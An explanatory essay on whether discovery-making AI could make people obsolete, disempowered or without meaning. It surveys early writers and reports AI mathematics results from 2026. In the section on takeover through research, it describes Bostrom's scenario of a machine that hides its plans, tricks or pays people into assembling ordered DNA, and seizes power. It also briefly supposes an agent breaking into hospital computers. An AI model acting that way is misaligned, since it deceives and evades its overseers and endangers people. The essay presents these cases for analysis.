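# Could AI that discovers new knowledge make people obsolete or rob life of meaning?

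## What does it mean to be displaced by a machine that only discovers things?

Knowledge-generating AI is AI that produces true, checkable findings that no person had before, such as the proof of an open conjecture or a new fact about how an enzyme works. Mathematics is the clearest case so far. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

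Nobody gets hurt when a machine proves a theorem, since the theorem was already true and anyone can ignore it. But the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said that the October release had "annihilated" his field of research. Klainerman (2026) quotes the remark in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay that treats extinction and obsolescence as separate questions and is sceptical about both.

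A person might lose a job, a say in how things go, or a reason to get up in the morning because of a machine that only added true findings to the world's knowledge. The fear of obsolescence is odder than the fear of losing meaning, because such a machine would seem to leave everyone better informed and nobody worse off. The three losses are different, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

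### The five steps of research

Research can be divided into five steps: choosing a question, trying to answer it, checking the result, understanding it, and putting it to use. A machine may take over one of these without taking over the rest. An old and easy piece of mathematics involves all five.

Someone adding up odd numbers notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The totals are all square numbers. The first step is choosing to ask whether this pattern continues forever, out of the endless questions one could ask about odd numbers.

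Attempting a proof means searching for an argument. Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and adding it gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². So if the pattern holds for *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1, and since it holds for 1, it holds for every *n*. Checking the argument means making sure that each line follows from the last. A patient reader or a computer can do this without any sense of why odd numbers are related to squares.

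Understanding comes from a picture. If you lay out pebbles in a square with *n* on each side, you can make the next larger square by adding a row along one side, a row along an adjacent side, and one pebble in the corner between them, which takes 2*n* + 1 pebbles. The pattern is also useful. Galileo found that a falling body covers distances in the proportion 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive equal stretches of time. Adding these distances shows that the total grows with the square of the time.

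The steps are the same in the natural sciences, except that scientists check claims by observation and experiment, while mathematicians use proof. A claim about a drug may therefore need a laboratory and several years of testing before anyone can rely on it.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* reports that Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, has observed that mathematicians have always framed their problems, planned and carried out the attack, verified the result and written it up themselves, and that AI could now split the job. Tao (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* why a split would matter. Solving a hard problem used to bring other benefits too: a new technique, a community of people who used it, students who learned it, and textbooks. Because these arrived together, mathematicians could count solved problems and assume the rest had followed.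 Once a machine pursues only solutions, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in the other benefits.

Tao divides problem-solving into five stages, which begin once somebody has a question. The first two are producing a proof and verifying it. The other three are writing the proof up clearly, having other mathematicians accept it, and giving it a place in the standard theory of the subject. The pebble example treats these three as one step, understanding. Tao warns that a major result may soon have a verified proof that no person understands well enough to explain, and he would call such a proof incomplete.

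The steps also make it easier to see where some people disagree. Klainerman and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagree mostly about choosing and understanding. Tsimerman predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible and thinks that even if machines took over theorem proving entirely, people would still decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating.

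### Language models, agents and Lean

Most of these systems have a large language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, a program with many layers of simple connected units, that learns from a vast quantity of text. When it makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve its performance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a later stage of training that suits mathematics well, in which developers reward the model when its answer passes an objective test of correctness. Many models also work through intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them with long problems.

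An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and choosing its next action. A simple chatbot answers and stops, but an agent can search the literature, write a program, run it, check the output and try something else. It can also delegate parts of the job to other agents. Bengio and colleagues include working with little or no human oversight in their definition.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof. According to *Theorem Proving in Lean*, a guide to the system, every inference and every line of calculation needs a justification from earlier definitions and theorems, down to the basic axioms. A deliberately small component called the kernel does the verifying. Lean's language reference describes the kernel as doing nothing except checking proofs, so a bug in the tools that help users write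 proofs cannot make it accept an invalid proof. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures the question people meant to ask.

In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people draw up roadmaps of the mathematics to cover, AI systems write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The project's recent results include Burnside's theorem, which mathematicians have known for more than a century, so for now it is building a library of known mathematics rather than discovering new results.

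Autonomous discovery is a new finding that a system reaches with little or no human guidance between the question and the result. Autonomy is a matter of degree. Somebody who types in a problem and comes back a day later to a proof has guided the machine very little. Klainerman guides it much more, through a constant dialogue that involves suggesting approaches, questioning the machine's arguments and correcting them.

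### Obsolescence, disempowerment and loss of meaning

People use "obsolete" to mean quite different things. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) quotes two examples. The first, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, is about what people can sell. In it, humans realise around 2029 "that they are obsolete", in the sense that only a few niche industries still have anything to offer a robot economy. The second is about how workers feel, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee describes as "a crushing feeling of futility".

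In the strict sense, people are obsolete at a task when nobody needs their work on it because machines do it better or more cheaply. The term applies primarily to particular tasks rather than to a person as a whole, so a mathematician might be obsolete at proving lemmas but still indispensable at choosing problems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace human participation, without any machine seizing power. In relative disempowerment, as the paper calls it, people keep their wealth, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Bengio and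 colleagues use a related term, passive loss of control, for a world in which people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for important decisions.

Loss of meaning is the loss of what makes a life worthwhile, either to the person living it or in fact.

Any of these can happen without the others. No employer needs the work of a pensioner who votes, but politicians want the vote, and the pension keeps arriving. A clerk under a dictator may be essential to an office but have no say in what it does. (This is disempowerment, but not the gradual kind, because it comes from a dictator rather than from machines.) An amateur chess player has for years been weaker than the software on a phone, and nobody needs the player's games, but they are still the best part of the player's week. A surgeon with a full operating list and a seat on the hospital board may find that none of it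 seems worth doing, even though the hospital still needs the surgeon and the board still listens.

People can also be content without having influence. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, in which people are happy and benevolent AI systems manage and control society. Measuring those people's happiness would not settle whether they had lost something important, because that depends on what is valuable.

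The cases prove only that the losses are distinct, and one may well lead to another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' labour. If so, mass obsolescence could eventually reduce the influence of the pensioner's vote too. The chess player is also an easy case, because an amateur earns a living elsewhere and never counted on anybody needing the games.

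Someone who loses a profession is worse off. Philosophers and economists often answer worries about lost work by pointing to other sources of meaning, such as family, play, hobbies and civic life. Scripter grants that these exist, and that some may even be better than a job, but doubts that they make up for the loss. Many societies still treat a steady job as proof of respectability, so people who lose their jobs also lose standing. People also build their projects and identities over decades, so it is hard to replace one source of meaning with another. Scripter limits the argument to a transition period, when machines have taken many jobs but much of the population still works. This loss might not arise in a world where nobody had worked for a long time.

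"Meaning" is also ambiguous because feeling that life has meaning may differ from its having meaning. A chemist might go home satisfied every evening after working on a problem that a machine solved last year, because her institute let her carry on without telling her. If meaning is a matter of feeling, she has lost nothing, but if it depends on really contributing something, she has lost a good deal without knowing it. A depressed nurse whose patients recover contributes something but may not feel that her life has meaning. The philosopher Susan Wolf's account, which Scripter quotes, requires both the feeling and objective value: "meaning in life arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Subjectivists reply that the person's own attitudes and commitments are enough. Scripter is a subjectivist, but adds that the commitments must have developed over the course of a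 life.

The distinction affects what can count as evidence. A survey can reveal whether scientists feel useless, but not whether the chemist's work still matters. And even if a machine has outdone her, that alone doesn't show that she or anyone else feels worse.

### Three sources of harm

Suppose an AI system works out how a certain bacterium escapes the immune system. This could harm people in several ways. The agent running the search might itself act harmfully, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers to get more data. Even if the system behaves perfectly, a terrorist might misuse the finding to make the bacterium deadlier. People might also be displaced, even if the system behaves well and nobody misuses the finding. Doctors might turn it into a vaccine, and the immunologists who had worked on the problem for twenty years might discover that nobody needs them for the next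 one either.

People looking for a culprit can easily miss displacement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain, the system that failed or the person who misused it. A technology can also do harm by changing everyone's situation. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading of the history, which scholars still dispute, this helped to cause the war and widen it. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody had to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such risks structural and counted the displacement of labour among them. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide the risks into malfunctions, malicious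 use and systemic risks, and they count effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic.

A better-behaved agent would have stayed out of the hospital's computers, and tighter control over publication might have stopped the terrorist, but neither remedy would have helped the immunologists.

It is less obvious that the immunologists' story is bad overall, since there is now a vaccine. Klainerman thinks less compulsory work could mean more time for family, friendship, learning and art, if people share the benefits widely. But a discovery can be good for the world and bad for the people whose work it used to be, and enough such discoveries might change who belongs to that group.

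The question of obsolescence and meaning is about displacement, which can happen without a machine doing harm or a person misusing it. Misuse does matter to the separate question of whether a machine that can discover things on its own has dangerous power, because a terrorist could use the same fact about a bacterium that a doctor uses.

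## How did early writers imagine machines displacing people?

Novelists, mathematicians and one terrorist described machines displacing people or overpowering them, and several imagined both, long before a machine could prove an open conjecture. A machine can displace people just by being good at what they used to do, because people will come to rely on it. To overpower them, it also needs some way of achieving its goals. From the 1950s, writers increasingly imagined it doing this through research, since a machine that can make discoveries can design better machines or weapons.

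### Displacement without an attack

In June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand. Butler applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than plants or animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. The pocket watch, for instance, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler predicted that machines would eventually regulate themselves, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

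Butler's letter imagines machines that harm nobody and are free of envy, greed and ambition. He expects them to look after people, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He writes that man would be "probably better off in his state of domestication". Butler then calls for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if readers find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

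The whole argument depends on that last step, from dependence to subjection. Butler, who was partly joking, takes it too quickly. Giving up wheat would also cause mass starvation, but people are not subject to wheat. Dependence becomes subjection only if it is one-sided. Butler partly recognized this, since he thought machines would depend on people until they could reproduce on their own, which he considered very remote.

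Butler reworked the letter into part of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a hidden country that has banned machinery. The Erewhonian professor behind the ban warns that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He argues that people who would never agree to hand over power can still lose it gradually, because each improvement is convenient in itself. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler gives the opposite view to another Erewhonian writer, who regards machines as extra limbs. On this view, a better machine makes its owner more capable and no less important.

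In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live without masters, alone in underground cells, while a worldwide Machine feeds them and connects them by screen. Vashti, a lecturer on music, belongs to a circle that longs for new ideas but rarely gets any. A writer in UnHerd observes that they most trust "tenth-hand" ideas, which have passed through a chain of commentators. The Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015) highlights a scene in which Vashti has to fly over the Himalayas and murmurs "No ideas here".

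In Forster's story, people die because the Machine breaks down and nobody understands it well enough to mend it. Each engineer knows only one part, and the world contains "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The Machine discovers nothing and has no ambitions, though its repair apparatus does drag Vashti's son Kuno back underground when he explores the surface. It could have been much less intelligent than Butler's machines and the ending would have been the same.

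Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that appeared in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial people made from synthetic flesh, and a factory sells them for $150 each. One robot replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, the business manager, says that other factories will "go pop like chestnuts" unless they buy robots at once. Domin, the general manager, admits that workers everywhere will lose their jobs, but promises that within ten years goods will be almost free and people will live only to perfect themselves.

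Alquist, the head of construction, answers that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness", and something good in service. Domin doesn't deny this, but replies that people who set out to transform the world cannot take account of what is lost. Ten years later, Alquist is laying bricks and praying for God to destroy the factory's work and return people to work. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman defends part of Alquist's view. He argues that work that meets other people's needs makes the worker's own life go better, but that pessimists overlook how bad most work is. Alquist's example reveals little about most work, because he is a manager who lays bricks by choice.

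In the play, robots displace people by outcompeting them. Births stop, and Dr Gall, the head of research, explains that people "are becoming superfluous". Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, manufacturers keep ordering robots, and governments want bigger armies. The robots take over for separate reasons. Governments have armed them, and Gall, to please Domin's wife, Helena, has secretly changed the formula so that a few hundred robots are more like people and resent their masters. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker.

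In 1920 Čapek could imagine machines taking over almost every job except the scientist's. The robots in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* do no research. In a line quoted by a Seton Hill University guide to the play, Domin says that they would "make fine university professors", because they remember everything and think of nothing new. This inability dooms them, since robots wear out within about twenty years and nobody left alive knows the formula for making more. Alquist spends his days trying to rediscover it, but he is a builder, and the robots have killed the physicist who might have succeeded.

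In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but saw some merit in this reasoning. Kaczynski imagined machines that do everything better than people. He argued that people would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until running society became too complex for any human to do intelligently. People would not have chosen to give up power, and the machines would not have seized it, but by then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

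In Kaczynski's account, each decision to hand work to machines is sensible when it is made, so it is hard to say where people should have stopped. But getting better results from machines doesn't make those decisions irreversible. A hospital that uses software to read scans can still pay to train radiologists. Kaczynski also had to assume that people would never pay to keep such skills.

Kaczynski also considered a world in which people keep control of the machines, which he thought was little better. A tiny elite would run the large systems, and everyone else would be superfluous. The elite might exterminate them if it was ruthless, but if it was soft-hearted it would give them comfort and wholesome hobbies, and would have to engineer away their need for purpose. Kaczynski compared these people to domestic animals, as Butler had, but without Butler's cheerfulness. He thought they might well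 be happy, even with no useful work and no say in anything.

Joy also discussed these ideas with the computer designer Danny Hillis. Responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That answer would not be reassuring about Kaczynski's scenario, in which gradual change is the danger. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quoted, described how machines could displace people economically. Robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would push prices beyond what people could afford, unless governments taxed the robots' output to support them.

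Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table*, which *Nature* published in June 2000, is a story about scientific discovery displacing people. It is written as an editorial from a future in which nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. The leading scientists are "metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos. They share their findings by digital transfer to the brain, which ordinary brains cannot receive.

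Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest interpret the work of metahumans. They decipher translated metahuman papers, take apart metahuman devices to learn the physics behind them, and study metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a collider under the Gobi Desert. Experiments have confirmed one decipherment, so the work isn't futile, and the editor hopes that interpreters will spot uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that gradually upgrades an adult's mind.

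These scientists have lost the prospect of ever making an original contribution again, even though nobody attacks them or competes with them and the economy is one of abundance. They have lost it because they can't understand the papers well enough to build on them. Victoria Herche and David Kern, in *Scientists and Their Discoveries* (2025), read the story as about power and who gets to construct knowledge. Chiang's humans certainly have no say in where research goes, but he tells us almost nothing about who governs, so the story is more about lost purpose than lost influence.

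### Takeover through research

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discussed machines displacing people and machines taking over within a few sentences of each other. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, he predicted that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines, which is close to the job Chiang's scientists end up with.

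Turing went on to say that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should eventually expect them "to take control", in a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He didn't explain how superior intellect would lead to control. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, which suggests he may have imagined a gradual shift rather than a sudden seizure of power.

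Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the idea that machines cannot be original. That idea was much older than electronic computers, and many people had concluded from it that machines would always stay under human control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener gave the counterexample of a checkers program that learned from past games by changing the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

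The rest of Wiener's argument is about speed. Steering requires information that arrives in time to act on, and a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. A machine may cause harm without any wish to do so, by finishing its task before anybody understands what it is doing. Wiener imagined a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that since people cannot correct such a machine halfway, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose "is the purpose which we really desire".

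Wiener ended the article with science, where the time scales are reversed and the individual moves faster than the overall process. Scientists see only a short stretch of that process and can hardly tell whether the whole serves human ends. He therefore rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to rush to use new powers. Speed is not dangerous in itself for a machine that only proves theorems, though, because people can study a finished proof for years before using it. The bottle factory example becomes relevant when somebody uses a result before understanding it, or lets the machine do so.

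I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined machines displacing people in scientific research. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it about its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, and "human scientists might have to take a back seat". Good also foresaw unemployment, and overpopulation from the end of disease, and hoped the machines would suggest remedies. He wanted only one such machine, under the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict.

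In 1965 he gave the idea its best-known form, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. These could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

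Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. The collection of his quotations on organism.earth stops there, as many others do, but Gizmodo includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A docile machine would displace people because nobody would need human inventors any more, while one that isn't docile may take over. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

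One better machine leads to an intelligence explosion only if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. That premise is missing from the list, and no definition of ultraintelligence can guarantee it. If each machine designs a successor 50 per cent more capable than itself, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, to 25 per cent, 12.5 per cent and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever even 2.4 times as capable as the first.

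In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, addressed how a machine without hands could gain power after an intelligence explosion. He listed six abilities that could give it strategic power, including social manipulation, hacking and technology research. A big enough lead in research could take the place of an army, because the machine could invent weapons or surveillance systems that nobody else could match.

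In one of Bostrom's illustrations, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine discovers enough about how proteins fold to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and gets someone to mix the deliveries by paying or tricking them. The mixture forms a crude molecular device, which the machine uses to build better ones.

Unlike the bottle factory, Bostrom's machine does harm on purpose, and it hides its plans until it is strong enough to carry them out. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and prevent interference, even if it hates no one. The hardest part to believe is the step from a design to a working device. Biologists usually find out what works by failing many times in the laboratory, but this machine has to succeed remotely and in secret, with a stranger doing the lab work. The New Yorker's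 *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, not least because AI could barely guide a robot to open a door.

### The scenarios in 2026

Doors turned out to be a bad test. Eleven years later OpenAI released its mathematical papers, while people still swept most of the world's streets and laid most of its bricks, so Čapek had the order backwards. Good had seen a hint of the real order, because by 1962 computers had already proved elementary theorems, sometimes more elegantly than their programmers would have. One program showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Proof suits machines partly because checking an attempt takes very little computing, so a program can fail a million times with little consequence, whereas a robot that drops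 a brick has to pick it up before trying again.

Chiang imagined findings coming from superior scientists with engineered brains and human parents, who publish in a form that people cannot receive. Instead, they are coming from language models, which write in ordinary language or in Lean, so anyone can get the results. Chiang's guess that people would be left to interpret the findings has held up better. In *Science as Hermeneutics*, a 2020 blog post, a theoretical physicist wrote that interpretation was already much of the job. For example, the standard method of calculating particle collisions implicitly contains every pattern that physicists look for, but they still have to find the patterns before they can use them. The physicist did not think that AI had reduced scientists to interpreters yet, but Tao's warning about verified but unexplained proofs suggests that this may be changing.

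Good guessed that his machine would arrive in 1978. He was more accurate about the method, suggesting that builders might need networks with partly random connections and would train them by reward and punishment. He did not foresee how much the machines would read. Čapek came closest to foreseeing it with Radius, a robot whom Helena puts in the library so that he can read everything. Radius decides that he knows everything for himself and does not want a master.

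Wiener's friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and the machine Belle earned the title of US master in 1983. Wiener's point about speed has also held up, since OpenAI released its hundreds of papers on a single day and specialists need far longer to read and judge them.

The slow drift that Butler and Kaczynski described is harder to assess, because it would take decades and involve much more than theorems. Butler thought machines would depend on people for as long as they needed help to reproduce, so one way to measure the drift is by how much help they still need. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, but people still make the chips, run the power stations and pay for both. For now, people and machines depend on each other.

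## How much do machines now discover, and what do people still do?

In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. People still did some of the work each time, but how much they did varied widely. In May, OpenAI's staff did little more than give a model the problem before it disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In September, they spent days guiding thousands of agents toward a proof about fluids.

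### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

A shrunken grid has more pairs of points one unit apart. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 12 others 5 units away. Four are in its own row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 points are one unit away, and there are about 6*n* pairs. In larger grids, some other distances occur even more often. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the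 best of these grids, in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*.

On May 20 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements contain at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, *n* to the power 0.014, reaches 10 only when *n* is about 10⁷¹. But the exponent for Erdős's grids keeps falling toward 1 as *n* grows, so a fixed exponent above 1 eventually exceeds it.

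Erdős's grids correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create more pairs of points at the same distance. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used techniques that algebraic number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for points on a plane.

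Erdős had posed the question, and OpenAI's staff included it in a collection of his problems they used to test models. The general-purpose model that solved it had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Outside mathematicians checked its proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether people now understood discrete geometry better and answered "a moderated yes", because number theory turned out to have more to offer the subject than they had suspected.

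Explaining the result also meant looking for related earlier work. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that there were "very similar ideas in the literature" that the model had not credited. She would call that omission malpractice in a person who knew of those ideas. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture a week after the announcement. People therefore chose, checked, explained and used the result, and the model did only the step that mathematicians had been unable to do for nearly 80 years.

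### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so infinite speed would mean the equations had broken down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

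OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) announced a proof that the equations can break down. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer, thinner and faster without limit while its total energy stays finite.

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already worked out the general strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build a solution from an infinite sequence of layers that are each well behaved but break down when combined. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But their construction needed a badly behaved external force, so the remaining task was to build a similar one with a smooth force, as the prize problem requires.

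OpenAI's staff heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove that fluids stay smooth. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to settle a question about the Euler equations. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They switched to a newer version of the model partway through, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

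The successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

By OpenAI's account, the staff managed the work as the head of a large laboratory would, but did not supply the missing mathematics. They chose the problem, noticed which line of work was going well, moved resources to it and made sure the groups heard about each other's progress. Codex did some of this management too, so an agent may be able to take over more of it.

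The rumours were about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, who were collaborating privately with help from several companies' models. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They had finished verifying it in Lean on August 22 but had wanted more time to make it readable.

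The pair had used OpenAI's products for unpublished work, so people asked whether OpenAI's model had benefited from it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use such tools for discoveries they have not yet published. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler result and denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

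The rumour was itself a contribution, whatever happened to the data, because anyone who hears that a problem has been solved knows a solution is possible and can spend millions of dollars on it with much less risk.

### The October release

OpenAI sorted its 722 papers of October 6 into 372 groups, one for each problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that anyone can pay for.

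Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI lists 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found. Most of the others are general proofs.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip of the plane between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Anthropic's model Claude in November, places them all on the line down the middle, at 1/2. In October OpenAI's model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8, and by symmetry none lies to the left of 1/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The result implies that the number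 of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this proof, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other papers in the release, and four papers in the release cite the zeta result. So the model is already using its own discoveries to make others, whereas people did that step after the unit distance proof.

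Lean now does part of the checking. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of the 372 problems, while the French article *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports them for 162 of the 722 papers, or 22 per cent. The percentages are compatible because there are nearly two papers per problem. The certified proofs are correct, but people still have to check that the formal statements match the original problems. This is easy for the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. A mismatch is more likely when a problem needs many new definitions.

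People have to judge the uncertified papers by reading them. By October 10, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. That is a low number for 722 papers, but few people could have read many of them closely by then. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months to understand the results and work out which contain new ideas. They have started with the zeta proof, which experts had worked through within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

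### What the success rate means

The success rate is about 9 per cent (372 out of 4,000). It is about 6 per cent if only full solutions count, and about 4 per cent if only problems with a complete Lean certificate count.

A success rate depends on which problems are on the list, so none of these figures is the model's rate on open problems in general. A list of famous conjectures would give a lower rate than a list of questions posed at the end of recent papers. Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with a 45 per cent rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop might just reflect a harder list, since it would be odd for the company's model to have become so much worse.

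The model's success rate is also hard to compare with people's. A list of open problems includes only those no one has solved, so people's past success rate on it is zero. For a fair comparison, mathematicians and the model would have to start on the same new problems at the same time.

The three-hour figure is an average for attempts that produced a result, and most attempts produced none. If the failures took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every problem on which it reported progress. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how long the failed attempts ran.

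Outsiders cannot settle these questions by repeating the experiment, because OpenAI has not released the model. It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for the rest readers have to trust its claim that one prompt was enough. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing closed models on advanced problems, but OpenAI replied that it needs such tests to develop its tools.

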